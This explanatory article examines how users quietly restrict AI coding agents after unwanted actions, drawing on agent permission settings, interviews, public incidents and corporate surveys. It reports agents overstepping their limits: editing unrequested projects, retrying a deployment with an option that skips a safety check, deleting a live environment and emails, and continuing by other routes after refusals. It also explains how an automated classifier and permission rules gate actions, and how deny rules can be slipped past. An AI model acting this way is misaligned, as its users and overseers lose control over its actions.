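# Silent de-scoping of AI agents as a sign of misalignment

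## What does it mean to quietly narrow an AI agent's permissions?

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are a well-documented kind. A programmer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent chooses the steps, reading the code, changing it, running the tests and trying again when they fail.

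An AI agent's permissions are the settings and credentials that determine which actions it may take and whether it must ask first. Someone who sees an agent do something unwanted can tighten its permissions, give it safer tasks or stop using it. Any of these responses is de-scoping. De-scoping is silent when the person does not report the unwanted action to anyone who could record or study it.

The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established term, and no published study found so far measures the practice directly. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Let the Agent Do It?*. They interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle agents' permission requests, then surveyed 115 more broadly. Several interviewees described agents doing unwanted things. The team cut a question about unexpected behaviour from the survey after a pre-test because fixed answer options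 felt too restrictive for the topic, so the study doesn't show how common unwanted actions are. It also doesn't measure how many people went on to restrict an agent or report it.

### What an agent may do, and who decides

Permission to read files is the mildest. By default, Claude Code can read the files in the folder where the user started it. Write permission covers creating, changing and deleting files. Permission to run commands allows much more, because a command can start other programs. Anthropic warns, for example, that a rule against reading a certain file does not stop a script from opening it. Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, give the agent access to any system that accepts them. Connected services, such as a browser or a code-hosting site the user has linked, also extend its access. An agent can also work with nobody there to answer its questions. When a script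 starts Claude Code this way, Claude Code by default refuses any action that needs approval, unless someone approved it beforehand.

Users, administrators and the product's maker all set limits on what an AI agent may do. The user picks a mode and writes permission rules. An administrator can impose settings across an organisation. One sample settings file in Anthropic's documentation blocks two kinds of file reading, disables the mode that skips permission checks, and makes Claude Code ignore users' own permission rules. The maker chooses the defaults and can change them or withdraw a mode remotely.

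When settings files conflict, a prohibition at any level overrides a permission at any other. Unless an administrator has locked the rules, a user can therefore tighten an agent's limits immediately and without anyone's approval, but may need someone else's consent to loosen them.

Telling the agent in conversation to leave a folder alone is weaker than setting a permission rule, because an instruction only influences what the model tries to do. Claude Code itself enforces permission rules, even if the model tries to break them.

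### The permission arrangements in a current coding agent

As of November 2026, Claude Code users can choose among several permission settings. In Manual mode, the agent stops and asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The user can answer yes, no, or yes and don't ask again about that kind of command. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

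Allow, ask and deny rules apply in addition to whichever mode is running. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A broad deny rule therefore overrides a narrower allow rule. For example, someone who denies every command for a cloud provider cannot also allow the harmless command that lists stored files.

In automated review, which the product calls auto mode, a second AI model called the classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. It blocks actions that go beyond the request, touch unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to follow hostile text that the agent has read. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to asking the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most subscription plans in August 2026, and recent versions start terminal sessions in it on every plan. The classifier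 does not check most file edits inside the working folder, because programmers can review them through version control, which records every change to the code.

The last arrangement has almost no checks. Deny rules still apply, and a few drastic deletions still trigger a prompt, but everything else runs immediately. Anthropic recommends this mode only on isolated machines. Auto-approving means letting an agent act without asking the user to confirm each action. Automated review and this last mode both auto-approve actions broadly, while an allow rule does so for one kind of action.

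### The steps of de-scoping

A user who wants the agent to do less has roughly these options, from the mildest to the most severe:

1. Refuse one action. In Claude Code a bare "No" normally stops the agent's turn, while a "No" with a comment sends the comment to the agent and lets it carry on. Either way the refusal covers that action only. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex during a debugging session, after which the agent stopped asking and continued by some other route. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals.
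2. Add a deny rule, which lasts beyond the session. The rule can remove a whole tool, or block a pattern such as all commands that begin with the word for "delete". Because it matches the text of a command, the same program started in another way can slip past.
3. Return to manual approval. This takes one key combination in a running session, or a line in a settings file for all later ones. The agent keeps its abilities but can no longer use most of them without a person's consent.
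4. Revoke a credential or disconnect a service. The user may do this outside the agent product, for example on the account page of the service that issued the access token.
5. Confine the agent to low-stakes tasks. No setting has to change. The user simply stops giving it work on live systems and keeps it for drafts and tests.
6. Abandon it.

The list is ordered by how much the agent loses, but users don't have to go through the steps in order. A single bad deletion could lead a user to skip straight to the last one.

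De-scoping is also a reaction to something the agent did, unlike ordinary caution. Another interviewee described a team that marks certain folders and commands as off limits before the agent starts. A deny rule written as a precaution can be identical to one that a user writes after an unpleasant surprise.

### Overreach, misalignment and capability failure

One kind of surprise is overreach, when an agent does more than its user asked for or intended, whether or not its permissions allowed it. In a case at Anthropic, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing data but chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account, and the classifier caught the mismatch.

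In a capability failure, the agent attempts what the user wanted but does it badly. For example, an agent asked to correct a date format might edit the right function but break every date in February.

Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against what its users or developers intend, as distinct from a lack of skill. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent whose deployment command failed a safety check, and the agent then retried with an option that skips the check. A single incident like this is overreach, but a model that did the same whenever a check blocked it, for many users and on many tasks, would be misaligned.

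In the same article, Anthropic uses "misalignment" more narrowly, for an agent that pursues a goal of its own, and wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. It classes much of the trouble it does see as "overeager behavior", in which the agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve. It lists honest mistakes separately, along with prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page to redirect the agent. On the broader definition, a steady tendency towards overeager behaviour counts as misalignment even if the agent meant to help every time. A company using the narrower definition can therefore consistently report no misalignment while recording many cases of overreach.

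Some cases are hard to classify. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. If the match was wrong, that looks like a capability failure. But trying to delete a job based on a guess, when it might belong to somebody else, looks more like overreach.

### Silent towards whom?

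A user can be silent towards the maker, the employer or the public without being silent towards all three. Silence towards the maker means sending no feedback and opening no support ticket. The maker may still receive telemetry, which is usage data that a product records and sends to its maker or to the customer's administrators. Anthropic describes its telemetry as operational metrics, such as latency, reliability and usage patterns, without code or file paths. Anthropic's *Data usage* explains that prompts and model outputs also travel over the network, because the model does not run on the user's machine. How long the company keeps them depends on the account type and the user's preferences.

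Silence towards the employer means that nobody tells a manager, administrator or security team about the event. The employer, too, may still receive some data. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, customers can have Claude Code export a detailed log of refused actions, mode changes, disconnected services and other events to their own collector, but someone has to switch the export on first.

De-scoping is silent towards the public when nobody posts about it, reports it in a news article or submits it to an incident database, which is a collection of reported AI failures and harms, usually built from such articles and submissions. An engineer might warn the company's security team without telling the maker or the public. If the engineer only complains to a colleague who keeps no record, the de-scoping is silent in every sense.

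Anthropic's staff are an exception because their employer also makes the agents. The company keeps an internal log of agents' misbehaviour, and it built a test set of 52 real overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it. A refusal alone therefore left usable evidence. The public has seen only the few examples that Anthropic chose to publish.

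### An invented example

The following case is invented. An engineer keeps three projects, called billing, website and reports, in one workspace folder, and starts Claude Code there in its default mode. The task is to rename a function in billing. The agent does so, finds functions of the same name in the other two projects, and renames those as well. All three projects lie inside the working folder, so the extra edits go through with no prompt and no review by the classifier. The engineer notices them in the list of changes, discards them before saving anything to the project history, and adds this to a personal settings file:

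```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "Edit(/website/**)",
      "Edit(/reports/**)"
    ]
  }
}
```

Of the three projects, only billing is now open to the agent's editing tools. The engineer tells nobody.

| Record | What it would contain | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Settings file | The two deny rules | The unwanted edits and the reason for the rules |
| Employer's telemetry, if switched on | Accepted edits, and later any edits that the new rules block | File names, unless someone enabled that detail; any entry for the new rules |
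| Maker's telemetry | General usage and performance figures | File paths, and so any sign that the edits hit the wrong projects |
| Support desk | Nothing | The whole episode |
| Incident database | Nothing | The whole episode |

Even the employer's log, the most detailed of these, would be hard to interpret. Claude Code labels a decision "config" whenever it makes the decision without asking the user, so both the unwanted edits and later attempts that the new rules block would have that label. Anthropic's list of loggable events doesn't include adding a deny rule.

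The fullest record would be the session transcript on the engineer's own machine, which Claude Code deletes after 30 days unless someone changes the setting. Anthropic might also hold the session's text for a time. That text would show the agent renaming functions in three projects but no objection, because the engineer undid the changes by hand.

A real episode began the same way. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had given an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed. It is unclear from the published account whether the practitioner then restricted the agent or told anyone who could have recorded what it did.

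## Why would a user restrict an agent rather than report what it did?

A user whose agent has edited the wrong projects can block its access to them, report what it did, or do both. The economist Albert Hirschman described a similar choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm or organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or complain to those in charge, which he called voice.

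Exit puts pressure on a firm through lost sales, but managers learn little from it about what went wrong, and most people who leave aren't trying to improve the firm. Managers learn more from voice. Hirschman thought voice should matter most where leaving is impossible or difficult, as it is for members of a family or a nation.

De-scoping is a kind of exit that usually takes little effort. It is also usually partial, which makes it harder for a firm to notice than the exit Hirschman described. A programmer who blocks an agent from two folders keeps paying the same subscription, so the agent's maker gets neither a complaint nor the drop in revenue that a brand sees when a shopper switches to a competitor.

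### The costs and benefits of a report

For a user who looks only at costs and benefits, restricting an agent makes sense when

*pL* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the agent repeats the unwanted action, *L* is what a repeat would cost the user, and *c* is the cost of the restriction, including any useful work the agent can no longer do. Reporting makes sense when

*q*(*S* + *aO*) > *k*

Here *k* is the burden of making the report and *q* is the chance that it leads to a fix. *S* is the value the fix would have to the user, *O* is its value to everyone else, and *a* is how much the user cares about other people's benefit, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as their own).

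The engineer in the invented example could add two deny rules in under a minute. A report would take longer, because the engineer would have to reconstruct what the agent did, remove anything confidential and find out where to send it. Restricting the agent first also makes *S* smaller, because once the rules are in place, a fix would only save the engineer the nuisance of keeping them.

A report can benefit other people far more than the user who writes it. To take made-up numbers, suppose a report takes 20 minutes to write and has a 1% chance of leading to a fix that would save the user and 10,000 other people an hour each. The user's expected gain is 36 seconds, while everyone else's totals 100 hours, or 300 times as long as the report takes to write.

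Selfishness alone is a weak explanation for this silence. A user who valued a stranger's time at about one three-hundredth of their own would still send the report if they believed that a fix was possible and that other people had the same problem. But a user who blames their own setup will think *q* and *O* are close to zero, so no realistic amount of generosity would make the report worth writing.

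Nobody has measured these quantities for users of AI agents. The inequalities show how silence could be reasonable, but not how common it is.

### Losing trust in automation

People sometimes decide less deliberately than this, according to research on human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished several ways people's use of automation goes wrong, including misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, often because of false alarms.

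Operators are more likely to stop using a detector if its designers overlook how rare the danger is. If one event in a thousand is dangerous, and a detector catches it but also flags 1% of the harmless events, the operator will get about ten false alarms for every real one. Distrust of one function may also spread to others. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a paper on air traffic control, considers a system that often gives false warnings of aircraft conflicts, using the same sound as its other alarms. Controllers might come to disregard the other alarms too.

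After one bad deletion, a user might similarly stop trusting an AI agent with email, even though it had always handled email well. The user would then have no email problem to report. Disuse can also begin without any overreach, for example when people tire of an agent's frequent requests for approval. Parasuraman and Riley cautioned that trust, workload and risk interact, and that large differences between individuals make it hard to predict who will use automation. Their account therefore gives a reason to expect some quiet withdrawal, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

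### Under-reporting in drug safety

Doctors face a similar choice when a drug harms a patient. Stopping the drug protects that patient immediately, while reporting the reaction mostly helps other patients. Researchers have measured how often these reactions go unreported.

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had found drug reactions through intensive data collection. In the median study, 94% of those reactions had not reached the relevant local, regional or national reporting system. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

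Doctors often failed to report serious reactions as well. In the five of ten general practice studies that allowed a comparison, a median of 95% of all reactions and 80% of the more serious ones went unreported. The median for serious reactions was 95% in five of the eight hospital studies, and 85% in another 19 studies that each looked at a specific serious reaction to a specific drug.

According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, researchers in Canada counted 674 cases over six years of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. The national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of them. But the same review cites a single-centre Australian study of 81 patients with severe skin reactions, where staff had reported 71.6% of cases. Reporting rates evidently vary, even for reactions of similar severity.

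Lack of time is only part of the explanation. A 2009 review strongly linked under-reporting to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes, according to its 2023 update, *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues). *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists*, a 2026 review, adds that many warnings about a drug begin when a clinician decides that an event might be important and worth reporting. An agent's user has to make the same judgement, probably with less training.

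Applying the 94% figure to AI agents would be a mistake. Hazell and Shakir could calculate it only because other researchers had independently counted the reactions, and nobody has a comparable count of agents' unwanted actions. Doctors also report harm done to patients, not to themselves, and have official channels for doing so. An agent's user is often the person harmed, which might make a complaint more likely, but the user may have no obvious place to send it and no agreed definition of what to report.

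Agent makers also have an advantage over drug companies, which can't watch what a pill does inside a patient. An agent's maker may hold the text of the session, even if that text shows no objection. Some of these differences would raise the reporting rate and others would lower it, so the drug figures are best read as proof that a reporting system can miss most of what happens, including serious harm, for decades.

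### What software practitioners say they restrict

The study by Salerno and colleagues is in the relevant field but measures something else. They held 18 interviews between June and August 2026, most lasting 30 to 45 minutes. Half of the interviewees worked in Sweden and the rest in Brazil, China, the Netherlands and Australia. Fourteen used AI assistants daily. The researchers turned recurring themes into a survey, which they shared through industry contacts, Reddit, LinkedIn and other networks. Of the 115 respondents, 107 continued to the questions about permissions.

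| Answer | Share of the 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| Would never give an agent access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never give it access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Would never give it administrator rights over the machine | 56.1% |
| Would never let it delete things | 23.4% |
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works | 69.2% |
| Set limits before it starts | 50.5% |
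| Let it run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |

People in this group commonly restrict their agents. Half set limits in advance, for example through configuration files, and 22.4% refuse to give blanket permission. But most of these answers describe caution rather than de-scoping, since a person can refuse administrator rights to an agent that has never misbehaved.

The interviews describe something closer to de-scoping. Besides the practitioner whose agent changed other projects in the workspace, an interviewee identified as P18 found that an agent with full permission sometimes did more than the task required, such as creating extra files and changing the project's README, the document that introduces the project. P18 also said they wouldn't want Claude to update anything on their machine.

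P12, the interviewee whose agent carried on after several refusals, said it had "worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do". Salerno and colleagues are more cautious, since the agent may have found a legitimate alternative. P12 also described an agent that asked to delete the computer's C drive, where Windows normally keeps its files, even though the agent was running in a confined environment. When a deletion is justified, P12 prefers to do it by hand.

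P12 and P18 each had an agent that overreached, or seemed to, and both now keep certain actions away from agents. This is consistent with de-scoping, but they may also have always been this cautious. The published account doesn't show whether their caution came before or after the incidents.

The study didn't measure reporting, so it is evidence that agents overreach and that users restrict them, but not that users fail to report what happened. Its participants also volunteered, and Salerno and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may contain too many people with strong experiences or opinions about permissions.

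When asked what they wanted from these tools, 57.9% of the survey's respondents chose a lasting record of the agent's activity and 56.1% chose finer control over permissions. Finer controls would make it even easier to restrict an agent, while a lasting record would make it easier to report what the agent did, since the user would no longer have to reconstruct events from memory.

### "I gave it too much access"

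A user who blames the agent might report it, but if they instead think "I gave it too much access," the obvious remedy is to reduce the access.

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, reasoned roughly this way after losing a database. He was using Claude Code to update a website when it began to destroy the live version, including a database with years of course data (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*). Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation had failed to distinguish what was real from what was safe to delete. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both plan and carry out the changes, which removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion. This is almost exactly what Parasuraman and Riley meant by misuse.

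Grigorev wrote about the episode and spoke to a reporter, but he directed his advice to other users, urging them to learn from his mistakes and add safeguards. Support staff at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, helped him recover the data, so the loss led to a support case at a company that did not make the agent.

Employers can assign blame in the same way. Meta had a security incident after an internal agent answered an employee's technical question on a company forum without waiting for approval. A second employee followed the agent's wrong answer and accidentally exposed company and user data to engineers who weren't authorized to see it. According to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Meta gave the incident its highest severity rating, but said it would not have happened had the engineer who followed the advice "known better, or did other checks".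 That may well be true, but anyone who stops at the engineer's mistake will not record that the agent posted without approval and gave bad advice.

#### The AWS outage of December 2025

The best-documented dispute over blame comes from AWS itself. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said that in mid-December 2025 AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. Employees said that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. Several employees also described an earlier disruption, which some of them linked to another Amazon tool. One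 senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The event affected one service, which helps customers track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. The company wrote that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change, and that it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon also called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", although its earlier statement to the newspaper had referred to "both instances" and said that the second did not affect a customer-facing service.

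The two accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible. Excessive permissions explain why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to. Whether the deletion was overreach or a capability failure depends on what the engineer asked for, and neither account includes the request. Someone who classifies the outage as "user error" has no reason to find out what the request was.

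Afterwards AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers depend on. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* argues that adding such safeguards only afterwards is hard to reconcile with Amazon's explanation of human error. That seems too strong. Peer review is a sensible response to a human's mistake as well as an agent's, so the restriction can't show what went wrong. LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) concludes that Amazon is probably right, technically, about human error, but that responsibility becomes harder to assign as engineers move from writing code to supervising agents.

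Amazon, which makes Kiro, knew about the outage and wrote an internal review of it. The public learned of it two months later, and only because employees talked to a newspaper.

Those employees may have found it hard to drop the tools. They told the Financial Times that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked adoption closely. Hirschman's theory predicts more voice where exit is difficult, and some of them did speak up, anonymously and to outsiders. An employee could also meet such a target by giving the agent only harmless work, which would attract no attention.

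People can also remove references to AI from internal records. Nolan describes Amazon documents, seen by CNBC and the Financial Times, that originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents affecting the company's website and app. According to CNBC, someone deleted that reference before a meeting about the outages, but it is unclear why. Amazon has said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause.

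### Who complains in public?

An obvious objection is that many people do complain about agents, sometimes to very large audiences. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, posted that she had told OpenClaw, an agent that can manage a person's email and calendar, to confirm before acting, but it began rapidly deleting messages from her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. The post drew close to 10 million views, and speakers discussed it on the main stage of a technology conference in Barcelona (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*).

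The case also appears in at least two collections of AI incidents. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempted deletion. It includes Yue's explanation that the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, which shortens a long session's history so that the model can keep working. The database created its entry on 18 June, nearly four months after the event.

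Users do sometimes report what an agent did, and reporting can work, but Yue was an unusual user. Ahmed notes that she had a modest following, so her job probably explains much of the attention, because an AI safety expert losing control of an AI agent is a good story. She also had the expertise to recognise what had happened, and because the inbox was hers, she could describe the event without exposing an employer's systems. Two of the engineers who spoke to Nolan about problems with AI coding tools insisted on anonymity, one of them because they were not authorised to discuss company matters with the press.

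Even Yue blamed herself, writing "Rookie mistake tbh" in a reply that IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces. She added that she had become overconfident after the same workflow had run for weeks on a small test inbox. At the Barcelona conference, Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, warned of "accountability laundering", in which companies excuse themselves by saying that the algorithm did it. In the cases of Yue, Grigorev and AWS, the blame instead fell on a person or a setting, and the agent's own choice got less attention.

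People are probably most likely to speak up when they have suffered a dramatic loss, can explain it, and have no employer or client to protect. Few would post about an unwanted edit to a README. This is an inference from a handful of cases, all from people who spoke up, so they can't show how many others stayed quiet, even if a report gets ten million views.

Public complaints about agents may even lead more users to restrict them quietly. In a study by Salerno and colleagues, participant P12 said that reading "horror stories" about agents had made them more cautious.

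## How often do people and companies pull agents back?

Nobody has counted how often silent de-scoping happens. The closest figures come from surveys in which executives say whether their companies have withdrawn an AI agent or seen one misbehave. Both seem common, at least in large companies. But the surveys contain very little about what happened to the agent's permissions afterwards, or whether anyone outside the company heard about it.

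### Rollbacks in customer service

*The AI Production Paradox* (Sinch, May 2026) reports that 74% of organisations that had deployed an AI agent to communicate with customers later had to shut one down or roll it back. An outside firm surveyed 2,527 directors, vice-presidents and top executives in ten countries for the report in January 2026. Sinch, which sells messaging and calling services to businesses, attributes the rollbacks to "a governance failure".

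| Main reason for a rollback | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Exposure of customers' personal data | 31% |
| Hallucination (the agent confidently stated something false) | 22% |
| Lack of auditability | 16% |
| Other | 4% |
| No rollback | 24% |
| Don't know | 2% |

The shares add up to 99%, so each respondent probably chose one answer, and the 16% is a share of everyone who answered. That is about 22% of those who had rolled an agent back. CX Dive, a trade publication, describes the 16% as unable to diagnose what went wrong, so these companies would have little to report about the failure even if they wanted to.

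Overreach is not among the reasons. Inventing a refund policy is a capability failure. A leak of customer data might be overreach if the agent fetched records nobody had asked for, but a badly configured database could also cause one.

It is also unclear how many companies the 74% represents. In the survey, 62% of respondents said their organisation had an agent in use. If the 74% applies to those organisations alone, as Sinch mostly describes it, about 46% of the sample had rolled an agent back. However, Sinch's chart refers only to "organizations".

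A rollback can also leave an agent's permissions unchanged, as when a company goes back to last week's version. Switching an agent off for an afternoon would count as much as dropping it for good. Greg Carlucci, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CX Dive that companies learn from live use what they need to adjust, including the tools an agent has access to. Taking a tool away would be de-scoping, but the survey doesn't count it separately. Few of these companies seem to be giving up on AI, as 98% of those polled were increasing their investment in it, according to IT Pro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service*.

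Technical leaders reported rollbacks more often than business leaders did, 77% against 69%. The gap suggests that some executives don't know about rollbacks their engineers have made, though some of it could come from the two groups understanding the question differently.

### Better detection or more failures?

Among companies that described their guardrails as fully mature, 81% had rolled an agent back. Sinch's main explanation is that companies with good monitoring notice failures that others miss, so they have more reasons to pull an agent. This is plausible, and drug-safety researchers also find far more harmful reactions when they look for them systematically.

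But other explanations would produce the same gap. Companies with mature guardrails may simply run more agents. Suppose each agent has an independent 10% chance of a rollback. The chance that a company with *n* agents has had at least one is then

1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 75% for 13 agents and 81% for 16. Three extra agents would be enough to explain the difference, with no change in how well anybody monitors them.

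A company may also have withdrawn an agent first, then built better guardrails in response and described them as mature in the survey. Mature companies might also have a lower threshold for pulling an agent, because they have rehearsed how to do it and find it easier.

Sinch doesn't consistently apply the detection argument, that a high rollback rate can reflect good monitoring. It warns that organisations reporting no failures may have "the least visibility into what’s happening". Yet it says North America is deploying agents "with the most success", when only 63% there had rolled an agent back and 34% had not. By the same argument, North America's lower rate could reflect poor monitoring.

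Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure, also argues that such infrastructure is the underlying problem. To tell whether companies with strong monitoring have more failures or just detect more of them, someone would need to audit a random sample of sessions at companies with strong and weak monitoring, using the same standard, and compare failures per session. Until then, the 81% is decent evidence that strong guardrails don't eliminate rollbacks, but poor evidence that agents with those guardrails fail more often.

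### Agents that exceed their limits

Other surveys ask whether agents misbehaved at all, and most of the sponsors sell products that would help with the problem. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (The News International, 2026) describes a Harris Poll survey of 685 chief information officers in eight countries for Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI. A month later, ServiceNow, which sells software for automating office work, had a much higher UK figure (Kelly, 2026, *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”*).

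The Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit organisation, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Its report, *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), discloses that the security company Token Security paid for the project and helped write the questionnaire. The Alliance also ran a survey for Zenity, another company that sells security for AI.

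Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an analyst firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security. They all worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents, according to Cequence's *94% of Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Aren't Over-Provisioned*. TechInformed gives the wording of EMA's main finding. BSI, the British standards body, asked about AI failures in general and cites the result in *Human by Design* (2026).

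| Source | Sponsor | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The News International | Dataiku | An agent broke company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers | 53% in the UK, 31% overall |
| Kelly | ServiceNow | An "agentic security incident" in the last year | 88% in the UK |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security | An incident related to AI agents in the past year | 65% |
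| Cloud Security Alliance | Zenity | An agent exceeded its intended permissions | 53% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Zenity | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
| TechInformed | Cequence | An agent acted outside its intended scope or authorised access | 65% |
| BSI | BSI | An AI failure in the last year | 75% |

The two UK figures are a month apart but differ by 35 percentage points, which is surely too much to be explained by agents getting worse. One counts "incidents", which can include near misses and stolen passwords, while Dataiku's counts only policy violations that affected the business or its customers. The samples also differ, so averaging the figures would be meaningless.

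Dataiku's UK figure probably comes from a small sample. An earlier Harris Poll survey for the company included only 75 British respondents out of 600, according to MSP Channel's *UK CIOs grapple with AI Agent control*. If the September poll had a similar number, the margin of error on the 53% would be about 11 points. The UK rate would still be above the overall rate of 31%, but the claim of "more than half" would be uncertain.

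The EMA and Zenity figures come closest to measuring overreach, because they concern agents that went beyond their limits. Neither figure establishes misalignment, since an attacker might have hijacked the agent, or nobody might have written down its intended scope.

All these surveys count companies, so a company with one bad event counts the same as a company with a thousand. EMA's 65% can therefore correspond to very different rates per agent. If every company ran 20 agents, each with the same independent chance of acting out of scope, a chance of about 5% per agent would produce the 65%. With six agents per company, it would take about 16%. About 43% of the companies ran between six and 20 agents and nearly 40% ran more, according to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026). Agents in the same company also tend to share a model and settings,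 so their failures probably come in clusters, in which case the same 65% would imply a higher rate per agent. None of this gives a rate per task, which someone comparing two models would want.

The surveys also miss any misbehaviour that respondents didn't notice, including by agents they didn't know existed. In Dataiku's poll, only 49% of the British respondents could provide an audit trail of what an agent had done, and 68% said it would take more than 24 hours to detect a malicious one. The Cloud Security Alliance found that, in the past year, 82% of organisations had discovered agents they hadn't known about.

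### What companies did next

Censuswide surveyed 3,221 executives for IBM in September 2026, at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) reports that 80% said an AI-related incident had reached the board or senior leadership. Of those, 40% had changed their AI governance policy or framework in response, according to *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026).

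This is only weak evidence against the idea that people keep quiet, because executives can only describe incidents they heard about, and an engineer who adds two deny rules doesn't usually report it to the board. A change in governance policy could also mean a new committee rather than a change to an agent's permissions.

The Cloud Security Alliance asked what happens when an agent exceeds its scope. The most common answer was human approval, at 38%, while 24% require a log entry and 11% block the action automatically. These figures describe standing policies, so they don't measure how often anyone has tightened one. Permission control was chosen as a priority by 19%, behind risk management and monitoring.

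EMA's figures suggest that companies rarely stop deploying agents altogether. Only 2.5% had paused deployment over risk or governance concerns, even though 65% had seen an agent act out of scope. This is compatible with Sinch's 74%, because EMA's figure covers a company's current status, while Sinch counted any past rollback. A company that rolled back one agent may still be deploying others.

Companies do drop individual projects. About 30% of agent pilots in EMA's survey had ended in an indefinite pause or a cancellation. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that security concerns were a major factor in 48.5% of these stalls. But a concern can arise before an agent has done anything wrong, and 67.8% of the companies had seen a security or governance review delay or stop a deployment. Dataiku's *7 Career-Making AI Decisions for CIOs in 2026*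 (2026) similarly describes gaps in traceability or explainability delaying or stopping AI projects before they went live. These delays and stops are ordinary caution and provide little evidence about how agents behave.

Many of the abandoned pilots kept their credentials. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) found that only 21% of organisations had a formal process for retiring agents. A company can therefore abandon an agent, the most drastic way to pull it back, without changing its permissions. Records of revoked access would miss these cases.

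In a survey by Apono, which sells software for managing access, 98% of cybersecurity respondents said security and data concerns had slowed agent projects, added review steps or reduced their scope, according to 24x7 Magazine's *Cybersecurity Concerns Slow AI Agent Adoption, Report Finds*. The figure combines all three responses, so a company that added one review meeting would count the same as one that took away an agent's access to its databases.

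Few if any of these surveys asked whether the company told the agent's maker, a regulator or an incident database. EMA did ask how organisations learn of out-of-scope behaviour, and seven of its 202 said they most often heard of it first from a customer or partner. In BSI's study, 47% of businesses had a formal process for managing AI incidents (Mills, 2026, *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*). Employees at the rest might not know how to report one.

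### American banks limit their own agents

Some companies cut permissions directly. On 23 November 2026, Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* reported that several large and mid-sized US banks were restricting agents they had developed themselves. Banks had already been stopping other companies' agents from operating inside customer accounts.

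Four people familiar with the matter said banks were limiting what their agents could access, for example by separating them from critical systems. Two of them said banks were restricting agents' credentials and authorising the agents for fewer activities and systems. One described limits on how long an agent can keep working, and backup plans in case a bank has to shut an agent down. These measures are much closer to de-scoping than anything in the surveys.

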